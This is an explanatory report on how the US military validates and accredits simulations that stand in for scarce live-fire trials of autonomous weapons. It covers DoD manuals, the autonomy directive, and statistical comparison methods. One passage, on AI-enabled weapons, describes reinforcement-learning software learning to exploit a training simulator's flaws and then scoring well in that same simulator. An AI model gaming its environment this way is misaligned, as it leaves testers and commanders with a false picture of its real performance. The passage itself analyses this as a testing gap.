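# Accrediting simulation to stand in for scarce live-fire trials of autonomous weapons

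## Why weapons testers turn to simulation, and the terms they use

Weapons testers use simulation to predict how a weapon will behave in situations they cannot stage with the real weapon. A simulation represents the weapon, its surroundings and its opponents, and may include real hardware or people. In the United States, a simulation's results count as test evidence only after officials formally accept the simulation for a stated purpose, a step called accreditation. *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood, Pace and colleagues, 2000) reports that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that works for the US military, has run computer simulations since the early 1950s. Testers rely on simulation more for autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, because the worst errors of these weapons should be rare and a small number of tests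 will seldom reveal them.

Suppose a commander is about to receive a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area looking for something to attack. The commander wants to know its failure rate, the probability that one engagement ends in a defined error, such as attacking a bus instead of a military truck. The program can afford thirty live shots, and the munition attacks a truck in all thirty. A weapon that attacked a bus once in every hundred engagements would still produce that result about three times in four. Thirty live shots can expose a very bad weapon, but they are too few to show whether the failure rate is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

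### What makes live trials scarce

A live trial tests the real weapon in a real setting, with or without a live warhead. The head of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), wrote in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that testing live across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". The report's chapter on ranges and targets, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, attributes the limits on live testing to range safety, security, cost and logistics.

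The cost of a live shot goes well beyond the price of the weapon. A missile shot uses up the missile and often the target, and testers must also track and record the flight. For tests over the Pacific, the Missile Defense Agency relies on two instrumentation ships that are near the end of their lives. Congress gave the agency $530 million in fiscal year 2025 toward replacing them. According to DOT&E, that sum pays for one replacement ship, part of its radar and part of the second ship, and the agency expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal years 2030 and 2031. A small drone needs no such ship, and testers can fly one over a road many times without a warhead, so for cheap autonomous weapons the price of a shot may matter less than the other limits.

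Modern weapons, both American weapons and the ones they would face, outrange the airspace over the test ranges, and DOT&E wants longer overland corridors with impact areas on land. For safety, testers also cannot release a weapon that selects its own targets near real traffic to see whether it avoids attacking civilian vehicles. Testing in the open exposes a weapon's signals and tactics to anyone with a satellite or a listening ship nearby. For secrecy, and because no range can field enough modern threats at once, the Navy and Air Force move some tests into a facility called the Joint Simulation Environment.

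Testers also need surrogates for enemy equipment, and many of these are poor or missing. The Navy lacks a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. Its supersonic target drone, the GQM-163, cannot yet fly the evasive maneuvers of the anti-ship missiles it is supposed to imitate. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to act as attackers when it tests air defense sensors.

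The shortage also reaches the simulations. Testers need live data to check a simulation, so every shot they cannot afford is also a missing check. They need trustworthy representations of enemy systems too, and for recent shipboard electronic-warfare programs, DOT&E counted only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. (A threat model is the part of a simulation that represents enemy equipment, tactics and decisions.)

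### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The American definition is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also sets guidelines for minimizing the probability and consequences of failures. The definition covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it depends on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The full wording, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a supervisor can override, provided they need no more input after activation. The munition in the example therefore counts as autonomous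 even if someone is watching and ready to abort the attack.

The definition may widen. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should also cover software that assigns targets to groups of drones. Under that definition, testers would have to simulate a network that passes targets among many weapons, a much larger task than simulating one munition over one road.

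### Kinds of simulation

Simulations differ mainly in how much of the real weapon they use. The Pentagon's accreditation manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations from physics equations to networks of test ranges. The munition's seeker, the sensor and software that must tell a truck from a bus, illustrates how the main kinds work.

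In an all-software simulation, a computer generates the road, the vehicles, the weather and the seeker's view of them. Nothing physical takes part, so testers can leave it running overnight and collect thousands of engagements. They may load the munition's actual target-recognition code, which distinguishes a truck from a bus, instead of an imitation of it. This is called software-in-the-loop, and every image the code receives is still synthetic.

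A hardware-in-the-loop simulation adds the physical seeker. Engineers mount it on a bench and project a moving infrared scene into its lens, so the results include real detector noise and processing delays. The drawback is that the hardware runs in real time, so simulating a two-minute approach to the target takes two minutes.

If a supervisor can override the munition, testers may also want a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which a person sits at a console and decides whether to step in. These runs are even slower. Operators get tired and learn the scenario, and testers can infer little about one operator's reactions from another's.

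Mixed live and virtual tests use real equipment on a range and simulate what is missing. DOT&E describes one such method, Open-Air Battle Shaping, which combines live aircraft and live ground-based threat systems with simulated weapon launches. Software calculates the weapons' flights and who would have survived. Other tools insert virtual threats into the live event. To test the seeker, testers might fly the munition without its warhead over a real road and add simulated buses to its sensor feed. DOT&E also wants the Pentagon to invest in a "credible synthetic range" where testers can expose autonomous systems to operationally representative conditions with their real hardware and software in the loop.

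### The vocabulary, applied to one seeker

The official definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Strictly, the department uses "model" for the representation itself and "simulation" for running it over time, but in ordinary use "simulation" covers both.

Testers start with the *intended use*, which is the question they want the simulation to answer and the range of conditions it should cover. For the seeker, the intended use might be to estimate how often it labels a bus as a truck by day, in dry weather, at distances of one to three kilometers. The official definition also includes details such as how testers will run the simulation and what kind of output they will take from it.

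*Verification* is checking that the programmers built the simulation as specified. Suppose the specification calls for a bus with a row of windows that look cooler than the body in infrared. The verifier checks that the software draws those windows in the specified place and at the specified temperature, but not whether real buses look like that.

*Validation* means measuring how closely the simulation matches the real world for the intended use. Testers drive real buses and trucks past a real seeker, count its mistakes, and compare the count with what the simulation predicts for the same distances and weather. If the simulation predicts two mistakes in a hundred and the true rate is five, the *validation error* is three percentage points. The recordings from those drives are part of the *referent*, the real-world data or knowledge against which testers compare the simulation. A referent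 can also include older measurements, published vehicle dimensions or the physics of heat.

*Accreditation* is the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for its intended use. Youngblood and colleagues call it a management judgment. In their definitions, verification is checking whether the builders built the simulation right, validation is checking whether they built the right thing, and accreditation is deciding whether it is appropriate for a particular use. An official who accredits the seeker simulation for dry days has not approved it for rain. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) states that accreditation is not a general acceptance of a model for any use.

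The *operational envelope* is the full range of conditions in which the armed forces mean to use the weapon. For this munition, that would include night, rain, dust, city streets, and an enemy who paints windows on trucks because the seeker looks for them. The intended use above covers only a small part of the envelope the commander asked about, so a simulation can be properly accredited and still leave most of the commander's question unanswered.

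### Two kinds of uncertainty

A bathroom scale shows why a large number of simulated runs can mislead. Suppose the scale reads two kilograms too high, and its readings also vary by about half a kilogram from one weighing to the next. If someone weighs a 50-kilogram crate a thousand times and averages the readings, the average will vary much less than a single reading does. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of weighings, to 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016 kilograms. The average will be very close to 52.0 kilograms, which is precise but still two kilograms too high, and even a million weighings would not correct that error.

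The jitter is *statistical uncertainty*, which comes from chance variation and shrinks with more samples. The two kilograms are a *systematic* error, which leaves *systematic uncertainty* because the person weighing the crate does not know how large the error is. According to the Department of Defense manual, systematic uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors and does not depend on the number of samples.

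The seeker simulation can be wrong in the same way as the scale. Suppose the programmers included only clean buses, but real buses are dusty, and dust raises the true rate of confusion from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A million runs would give the commander an estimate very near one in a thousand, with a chance error of about three in a hundred thousand, but the true rate would be ten times higher.

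Testers can check a simulation against live trials, just as they can check the scale with a certified weight. Either check shows the error only under the conditions tested. A 20-kilogram weight reveals the scale's error at 20 kilograms, but the error may be different at 90. Similarly, testers can use live trials on dry days to learn how accurate the simulation is in dry weather, but not in rain. The manual accordingly allows that a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others.

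The manual requires validation reports to put numbers on both kinds of uncertainty, even where no live data exist for comparison. It suggests repeated random runs or rough educated guesses, which physicists call Fermi estimates. Random runs help with things the analysts know to be uncertain, such as how warm a bus engine gets, but not with factors nobody thought of, such as dust. A rough guess at an unknown error is probably better than leaving it out, but readers should not trust it more because it appears beside the results of a million runs.

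### Three jobs for a simulation

How much a simulation's flaws matter depends on what testers use it for. They may use it to plan live trials. Before firing thirty shots, they run the simulation across the weapon's operating envelope, find the conditions where the seeker seems to perform poorly, and use the shots to test those conditions. The Department of Defense manual makes this part of a repeating cycle of prediction, live test and refinement. A flawed simulation will waste some shots on the wrong conditions, but the evidence still comes from the live results.

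Testers may also use simulation to find faults. The Pentagon guidebook mentions extreme conditions and rare events among the things a simulation can reproduce. Engineers can check each apparent fault separately. If a simulated munition attacks a bus at dusk, they can examine the software, repeat the scene on the hardware bench, or drive a bus past the seeker at dusk. They then fix the fault if it is real, and have lost some time if the simulation was wrong. A search that finds no faults is weaker evidence, because a fault may lie in something the simulation leaves out.

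The use of simulation is disputed when testers want to count simulated engagements as evidence for the failure rate the commander asked for, in place of live engagements that nobody can afford. A simulation run whose result counts as official test evidence is called a *run for record*. Testers can't check such a result against live trials in the usual way, because if they had enough live trials to confirm a failure rate of one in ten thousand, they would not need the simulation to estimate it.

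There is a reasonable case for using simulation this way. Without it, the commander has no estimate for most of the envelope and will probably have to decide about the weapon anyway. Where live data are scarce, the manual lets testers validate the simulation piece by piece, along with the connections between the pieces, and use physical law to extend results from tested conditions to untested ones. That works well for a missile's flight, where the physics is old and well measured. It is much less clear what law would predict how a seeker tested on clean buses will classify dusty ones. The manual also says that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation, and the guidebook says that simulation "can only approximate the actual system regardless of the investment". An approximation may be good enough to estimate how often a common error occurs. But if an error should happen once in ten thousand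 engagements, a small flaw in the simulation can throw the estimate off by more than the error rate itself.

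## How the US military accredits a simulation

The US military accredits simulations under Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, which took effect on December 9, 2024 and replaced three older DOT&E memoranda. The manual applies to any simulation that supplies official test results in place of live data a program would otherwise need. A broader instruction, 5000.61, covers simulations the department uses for any purpose and lets officials match the effort to the importance and risk of the decision. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its manuals, so a program starting now should check whether the 2024 text still applies.

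Suppose the Army is buying the loitering munition from the earlier example and wants to use a simulation of its seeker as official evidence. The program is on the oversight list, so DOT&E supervises its operational and live-fire testing.

### Who does what

A program manager runs the purchase and finds the money and range time for the live trials that will check the simulation. A simulation manager builds, maintains, verifies and validates the simulation. The operational test agency, which for the Army is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, accredits it. This agency is separate from the program office, so the officials who accept the simulation neither built it nor need the munition to succeed. If the question were how much damage the warhead does to a truck, a live-fire test organization would accredit the simulation instead.

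| Step | Who does the work | Who approves or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation strategy, part of the program's overall test plan | A working group that the program manager sets up | DOT&E approves it |
| Accreditation plan, with acceptability criteria | Operational test agency | The agency coordinates it with the simulation manager |
| Validation plan | Simulation manager | DOT&E reviews it |
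| Live data collection | Program manager schedules and funds it | The agency confirms that operational tests capture the data |
| Validation report | Simulation manager | The program manager, the test team and DOT&E receive it |
| Accreditation | Operational test agency | DOT&E can waive the requirement to accredit before runs for record |
| Runs for record | Operational test agency plans them | DOT&E analyzes the results independently |

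Other agencies have authority over parts of the simulation. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final judgment on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain. For the seeker, that would mean the enemy trucks and the road, respectively. The instruction does not clearly assign the civilian buses to anyone, even though mistaking a bus for a truck is the error the commander most wants to avoid. The program would presumably have to measure the buses itself.

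### Setting the standard before collecting data

The team first writes down the intended use, which here is the daytime, dry-weather question about buses described earlier. The test agency then writes an accreditation plan containing the acceptability criteria, which set how closely the simulation must match reality and how much uncertainty the agency will tolerate. One criterion might be that the simulated rate of confusion falls within two percentage points of the live rate at every distance.

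The Department of Defense manual calls for this plan at the start of the process, which makes it harder to loosen the criteria after disappointing results. The manual sets no numbers, so an agency could follow it and still adopt the two-point criterion, which is useless for judging a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

Next, the simulation manager writes the validation plan, following the outline in Military Standard 3022, the department's template for these documents. Instruction 5000.61 only recommends the templates, but Manual 5000.102 makes the outline compulsory for validation plans. The plan lists what testers will measure, which conditions they will vary, which statistical methods they will use and how they will track software versions. It must also describe any condition that testers will hold fixed or the simulation leaves out, if that condition could significantly change the results.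 Under this rule, the plan would mention the missing dust from the earlier example only if someone on the team suspected that dust mattered.

DOT&E must receive the finished plan at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record. The wording seems unclear about which event sets the deadline. If it is the runs for record, DOT&E might first see the final plan after the live trials, too late to ask for more flights at dusk. The manual tells simulation managers to share drafts "early and often", which should help if they do it.

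### Collecting live data

Testers now fly the real seeker past real buses and trucks. The live conditions have to match those in the simulation so that the results are comparable. For example, testers cannot use a flight past a clean bus at three kilometers to check the simulation's prediction for a dusty bus at one kilometer.

The manual refers testers to power analysis, which calculates how many passes they need to detect an error of a given size. Suppose the simulation predicts that the seeker will mistake two buses in a hundred for trucks, and the true rate is five in a hundred. The testers plan 200 independent passes over buses and will reject the simulation if they count eight or more mistakes. They would catch the error about 79% of the time, and would wrongly reject an accurate simulation about 5% of the time. None of these passes needs a warhead, so the program can probably afford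 them.

Testers may not validate a simulation with data that its builders used to create, fit or train it. Engineers can usually adjust a simulation until it matches a particular set of recordings, so the match is weak evidence that it will predict anything else well. The rule is sensible, but it leaves less data for validation. If engineers use the first hundred of two hundred passes to correct the temperature of the simulated bus windows, only the second hundred can count toward validation. The chance of catching the error then falls from 79% to about 56%, at about the same risk of a wrong rejection.

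The rule also complicates the cycle of prediction, live test and refinement that the manual calls for. Testers can check a prediction against live results, but once engineers have used those results to correct the simulation, the testers need fresh results to check the corrected version. A program with thirty live shots can repeat this cycle only a few times.

Programs must also plan their live trials to keep extrapolation to a minimum. For the seeker, that means spreading the passes over different times of day and the full range of distances, instead of flying all 200 at noon at two kilometers. Where live data are unavailable, the manual suggests other ways to learn what, if anything, the simulation can contribute:

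- In a sensitivity analysis, engineers change an assumption, such as the warmth of a bus engine, and see how much the results move. They learn which assumptions matter, but not which are correct.
- They can compare the simulation with a more detailed one. Agreement between the two is weak evidence if both teams worked from the same recordings of clean buses.
- They can ask experts to review the results. An expert may notice that a simulated bus looks wrong, but is unlikely to know whether the seeker will confuse it with a truck once in a thousand passes or once in a hundred.

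The test agency may refuse to accredit the simulation for conditions without live data. The manual does not require it to refuse, so the decision depends largely on the agency's judgment. Extra simulation runs cannot make up for missing live data, because they do not change the systematic uncertainty.

### Accreditation and the runs for record

After comparing the live and simulated results, the simulation manager writes a validation report. The report has to give the uncertainty estimates, the simulation's assumptions and limitations, and the live data behind the validation. The test agency weighs the report against the criteria it set at the start. If the agency is satisfied, it accredits the simulation for the part of the operational envelope where validation is complete, and explains in its own report how much the remaining uncertainty matters for the intended use.

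The agency cannot adopt an earlier accreditation without reviewing it. If the Navy had already accredited the same software for a missile that attacks ships, the Army's agency would still have to decide whether that work applied to trucks and buses. The Department of Defense instruction helps with this review by requiring a record of the exact software version, the intended use, the criteria and the person or office that made the decision.

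The agency then holds a readiness review, and the runs for record can begin. For programs on the oversight list, accreditation must come before these runs unless DOT&E approves a waiver. The Department of Defense manual lists no conditions for granting one. A waiver is risky because officials would already know whether the munition had passed when they decided whether to trust the simulation. They would be under pressure to accept the simulation if the munition did well, and the program office would have a reason to attack the simulation if it did badly.

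Accreditation does not bind DOT&E. Its analysts examine both the validation and the runs for record, and decide for themselves how to use them in DOT&E's own evaluation of the weapon. Even if the Army's agency accredits the seeker simulation properly, DOT&E could give its results little weight. This second check covers only programs on the oversight list. A small purchase of cheap drones might not be on it, and then more would depend on the test agency's decision.

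NATO countries have a comparable method, the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation. NATO's research organization helped develop it, and the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization began publishing it in 2012. Analysts start with the decision the simulation is meant to support, break it down into criteria, and collect evidence for each one. They then use the evidence to write an argument that ends with a recommendation on whether to accept the simulation. As in the American process, someone other than the analysts makes the final decision. The NATO method is a guide that each country can adapt, whereas American programs must follow the American manual, which specifies which office decides.

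### The legal limit on simulated tests

Congress does not allow even an accredited simulation to replace operational testing of a major weapons program on its own. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code bars such a program from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. For this purpose, an assessment "based exclusively on" computer modeling, simulation or an analysis of program documents does not count as operational testing. Section 139 of the same title defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions and the evaluation of its results.

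Section 4171 bars programs from relying exclusively on simulation, but it sets no ratio of live to simulated engagements. A program could combine thirty live shots with a million simulated ones without breaking this rule. DOT&E checks the balance, since it must approve the test plan as adequate before operational testing starts. The rule also applies only to major programs, and a cheap munition may not qualify as one.

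The law guarantees the commander some live evidence about a major weapon, but it cannot guarantee that this evidence will cover rare errors. A program could satisfy section 4171 with live trials that show the munition usually hits trucks, yet rely entirely on simulation to estimate how often it attacks buses.

### Extra rules for AI-enabled weapons

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also called Manual 5000.101, adds rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on the same day as the accreditation manual and refers programs to that manual for accrediting their simulations. Test plans must include simulation to support testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which for the munition would include a crowded road with one military truck on it. Testers must combine the live weapon with simulated elements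 to explore how it fails without endangering anyone. When they validate this mixed setup, they must focus on how faithfully it represents the weapon's performance and its surroundings.

Much of the new material concerns data. Developers train the target-recognition software on one set of images, tune it on a second and measure its performance on a third, which they share with the testers. The manual adds an independent test set. Testers keep this set from the developers, and it shares no images with the others. It must represent operational conditions and contain examples unlike those in the training data. For the seeker, testers might include images of buses with missing windows or cargo on the roof. The images may be real or synthetic, and test plans must make clear which are which.

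AI developers use their second data set, which they call "validation data", to adjust the software. Data used to validate a simulation must play no part in building it, so the shared term can cause a serious misunderstanding. The risk is greatest when the simulation contains the munition's real target-recognition code, because the trained software is then part of the simulation. An engineer who checked that simulation against the developers' validation images would arguably break the rule in Manual 5000.102.

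The Department of Defense manual also covers some ways AI differs from ordinary software. Developers can train a model twice on the same images and get two models that behave differently, so testers need to know which one they have. Engineers may compress a model to fit the munition's small computer, and testers must consider whether compression has changed its behavior. The manual also calls for measures of how closely the test data resemble the environment where the weapon will operate. Such a measure could show that the test set contains no dusty buses, if someone has data on how common dust is.

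The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labeled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes the language models that might plan an attack or assign targets to a group of drones. The department intends to extend the manual to these methods when their test procedures mature.

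Some testing rules still apply to excluded weapons. If developers used reinforcement learning to teach the munition how to search a road, the Army would still need to accredit any simulation it used for official results, but the program would have no dedicated procedure for testing the learned search behavior. It is unclear how the exclusion applies to a weapon with several AI components, such as a seeker trained on labeled images and a search routine that learned by trial and error. The sensible reading is that the manual still covers the seeker, but a program office could argue otherwise.

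The missing procedure matters especially for simulation. Developers often train reinforcement learning systems in a simulator, where the software can practice millions of times and may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated buses never drive behind trees, a munition may learn to attack anything that comes out from behind a tree. Testers who then score it in the same simulator would see excellent results. The rule against validating a simulation with the data used to build it does not address this problem, because it does not stop testers from using the simulator that trained the weapon. Testing in a separately built simulator would help, as long as its builders did not copy the mistake.

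The Pentagon's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems partly fills the gap. Engineers do developmental testing to find and fix faults while they are still designing a weapon, so a program can use the guidebook to plan early tests of autonomous behavior. But the guidebook is advisory and does not set the standard that an operational test agency must apply before the weapon reaches troops.

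### Testing under the autonomous weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, applies regardless of the learning method the developers used. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing, even for weapons that DOT&E does not oversee. The testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data.

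The directive gives no maximum failure rate, so a tester cannot look up whether one wrong attack in ten thousand is acceptable. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and it states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The standard of testing should fit the consequences of an error, so a munition that might kill many civilians needs stronger evidence than a device that can only jam a drone's radio.

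The munition would also need senior approval twice, because it attacks targets that no operator has selected and does not qualify for an exemption, such as the one for supervised weapons that defend a base. Before formal development, three senior officials check that test plans are in place. Before fielding, a slightly different group of three checks that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and have shown that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

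The directive barely mentions simulation. Its rules for software changes after initial operational testing require testers to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, but it does not limit how much of the original evidence may come from simulation. A program could therefore try to show "sufficient confidence" largely with simulated engagements, and reviewing officials would have to judge whether the simulation justified that confidence.

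These requirements may soon change. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 2026, gave the department until September 3 to update the directive. It also requires annual reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. No revised version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the testing requirements.

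Critics worry that a quick rewrite will weaken those requirements. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. The worry is reasonable, since realistic testing takes time and a program manager in a hurry may well see it as a barrier. But a policy written in January 2023 probably does need revision, and annual reviews could let the department add testing rules for newer kinds of AI. The new directive cannot override section 4171, so major programs will still have to carry out a live field test.

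## How simulated results are compared with live results

After the live trials, the simulation manager must work out how closely the simulated results agree with the live ones. Testers call this agreement "fidelity". They can measure it in several ways, and a simulation that passes under a weak method can fail under a stronger one.

### From expert review to paired runs

In expert review, the weakest method, operators or engineers watch the simulation and judge whether its results look reasonable. The Department of Defense guidebook ranks the evidence behind a simulation on a nine-level scale, with expert judgment at the bottom and data from real operations at the top. In DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), Michael Gilmore, then the office's director, complained that agencies had accredited simulations after someone compared plots by eye and found them "close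 enough". He accepted such comparisons as part of validation, but not on their own.

A better method is to compare a summary statistic, usually the average. The standard tool is the t-test, which divides the gap between the live and simulated averages by the gap's standard error, the amount by which it typically varies through chance. The weakness is that very different results can have the same average. Suppose testers measure how far the munition lands from the truck:

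| | Miss distances in ten engagements (meters) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Live | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 12 | 3 |

The simulation passes because its average miss distance exactly matches the live average, even though one live munition missed by 12 meters and no simulated one missed by more than 5.

Testers can compare the whole distributions instead. For each distance, they plot the share of engagements that missed by that much or less, with one curve for the live results and another for the simulated ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the curves. Here that gap is at two meters, where the live curve is at 70% and the simulated curve is at 30%. With ten results on each side, the gap would have to exceed roughly 60 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the simulation passes again.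 The test also doesn't measure how bad the worst miss was. If the munition had missed by 120 meters instead of 12, the largest gap would still be 40 points.

The area metric does take the size of the miss into account, because it measures the whole area between the two curves:

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

F(x) is the simulated share of misses at or below distance x, and S(x) is the live share. When both lists are the same length, testers can also find the area between the two curves by sorting the lists, pairing them off and averaging the differences. For the table above, the area is 1.4 meters, and half of it comes from the 12-meter miss. If that miss were 120 meters, the area would be 12.2 meters. Because the result is in meters, a test agency can easily write it into an acceptability criterion. The agency still needs a separate estimate of how much area chance alone would produce, since two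 batches of ten shots from the same weapon would also differ a little.

The guidebook extends this method to simulations with inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as how dusty the buses will be. Engineers run a full set of engagements for each plausible dust level. Each set gives a curve, and together the curves form a band called a probability box. The engineers measure the area between the live curve and the band, and widen the band by that amount on both sides. A good match is weak evidence if the original band was very wide. If the simulation predicts that the seeker will confuse between 1% and 40% of buses, almost any live result will fit.

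The strongest method is the paired run, in which testers record the conditions of a live pass, such as distance, wind, sun angle and bus temperature, and recreate that pass in the simulator. Suppose miss distance varies by about five meters from pass to pass, mostly because of wind. Ten live passes then determine the average miss to within about 1.6 meters (5/√10). If the simulator reproduces the wind on each pass, the differences between live and simulated misses might vary by only one meter, and the same ten passes would determine the simulator's average error to within about 0.3 meters.

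Pairing also works for yes-or-no results. The simulator gives a probability of confusion for each pass, and testers check its calibration. If it gives a 40% chance on each of twenty passes, about eight should end in confusion. Testers also check discrimination, which is whether confusion happens more often on the passes given a higher probability. A simulator might predict ten mistakes at dusk and none at noon when the reverse is true. The totals would match, and only a comparison of individual passes or conditions would reveal the error. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation* lists averaging validation results across conditions as a common pitfall.

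Some scores for paired results are misleading when errors are rare. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. If the seeker misidentifies one bus in a hundred, a simulator that always predicts a zero chance of this error scores 0.01, which looks excellent even though the simulator never predicts the only error the commander asked about.

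### Why "no significant difference" is not validation

Most of these tests assume that the simulation and reality agree, and testers reject that assumption only if the live data strongly contradict it. A simulation therefore passes when there are too few live data to contradict it. The guidebook warns that agreement is "impossible to prove" this way, but a validation report can easily present "no significant difference" as proof.

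Suppose the simulator predicts that the munition will hit its target 90% of the time, but the true rate is 70%. Testers fire ten live shots and use a one-sided test at the 5% level, which means they accept at most a 5% risk of rejecting an accurate simulator. A munition with a 90% hit rate would score seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time and six or fewer about 1% of the time, so the testers reject the simulator only at six hits or fewer. A munition with a 70% hit rate would score six or fewer only 35% of the time. About two times in three, the testers would find no significant difference even though the simulator is wrong by 20 percentage points.

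This 35% chance of catching the error is the test's *power*. It rises to about 76% with twenty shots and 84% with thirty. A program that wants its simulator to pass therefore has a perverse incentive to fire fewer shots.

The guidebook has an even smaller example, taken from the *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* by Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2019). The simulation succeeded in 8 of 22 runs and the real system in 1 of 4. Fisher's exact test, which compares success rates in small samples, gives a p-value of 1, meaning no evidence of a difference. But with just four live trials, testers could have rejected the simulation only if all four had succeeded; even four failures would not have produced a significant difference.

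Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Testers start by assuming that the simulator is wrong by at least a stated margin, and accept it only if the live data rule that out. If the simulator predicts a 90% hit rate and the margin is ten percentage points, they assume that the true rate is 80% or lower. Ten hits in ten shots would not rule that out, because a munition with an 80% hit rate would manage that about 11% of the time. Fourteen hits in fourteen shots would, but even if the simulator is exactly right, the munition will hit fourteen times in a row only about 23% of the time.

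To give an accurate simulator an 80% chance of passing, the testers would need about eighty live shots. With thirty, they could manage similar odds only by widening the margin to 20 points. (This version guards only against a simulator that is too optimistic. A full equivalence test would also check that the true rate is not much higher than predicted.)

With too few shots, an ordinary test passes many bad simulators, while an equivalence test fails many good ones. Failing a good simulator is usually the safer mistake for a weapon that might attack a bus, and it gives the program a reason to collect more data. Equivalence testing also suits accreditation because a criterion such as "within two percentage points of the live rate" already states a margin, but the guidebook gives it only a short paragraph and spends many pages on ordinary tests.

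Large samples cause the opposite problem in an ordinary significance test. If testers could fly ten thousand captive passes, with the seeker aboard an aircraft and no warhead, they would almost certainly find a statistically significant difference between a predicted rate of 90% and a true rate of 89%, even though that difference would not matter for most purposes. The guidebook therefore advises programs to decide first how large a difference would matter, and then plan enough trials to detect it.

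The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a framework to determine how often a given validation method would catch a bad simulation. *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models* describes the framework.

### Getting more from a few live trials

When live trials are scarce, engineers can study how the simulation behaves across the full range of operating conditions and use the results to choose the trials. Simulating every combination of conditions is usually impractical. For example, distance, speed, wind, temperature and sun angle at ten levels each make 100,000 combinations. A *space-filling design* spreads far fewer runs evenly across the range. In a common type, the Latin hypercube, an engineer with fifty runs divides each condition's range into fifty slices and arranges the runs so that each slice contains exactly one run.

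The guidebook's rule of thumb is at least ten runs per condition, and more if the results change sharply or vary by chance. Such a design can still miss a narrow problem. If glare blinds the seeker only within a two-degree band of sun angles, fifty runs spread over 90 degrees would put about one run in that band.

Engineers then fit a *statistical emulator* to these runs, a fast approximation that predicts what the simulation would produce under conditions nobody has run. One common type, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and its predictions become less certain farther from the simulated points. For each live pass, engineers can use the emulator to calculate a range that should contain the live result 95% of the time if the simulation is accurate. Out of twenty passes, about one should fall outside its range by chance. If six did, the simulation would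 almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and engineers could start looking for the error in the conditions of those six passes.

An emulator copies the simulation's mistakes and omissions, such as a lack of dusty buses. Its uncertainty also depends on the distance from the nearest simulated run, not the nearest live trial, so it can be low for rain that no real seeker has flown through. According to the guidebook, statistical models can help extrapolate to conditions without live data, provided that experts judge the result. Gilmore's memo was harsher, describing the use of a simulation outside the conditions where testers had validated it as "extremely dangerous" if the physics, timing or threats there are significantly different.

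The other way to make do with few live shots is to validate the parts separately. Testers can check the seeker on captive passes, the warhead on a stand and the steering in unarmed flights, all of which cost less than full live shots. They can collect hundreds of results for a part when they could afford only thirty for the whole weapon. It's also easier to trace an error in a part to its cause.

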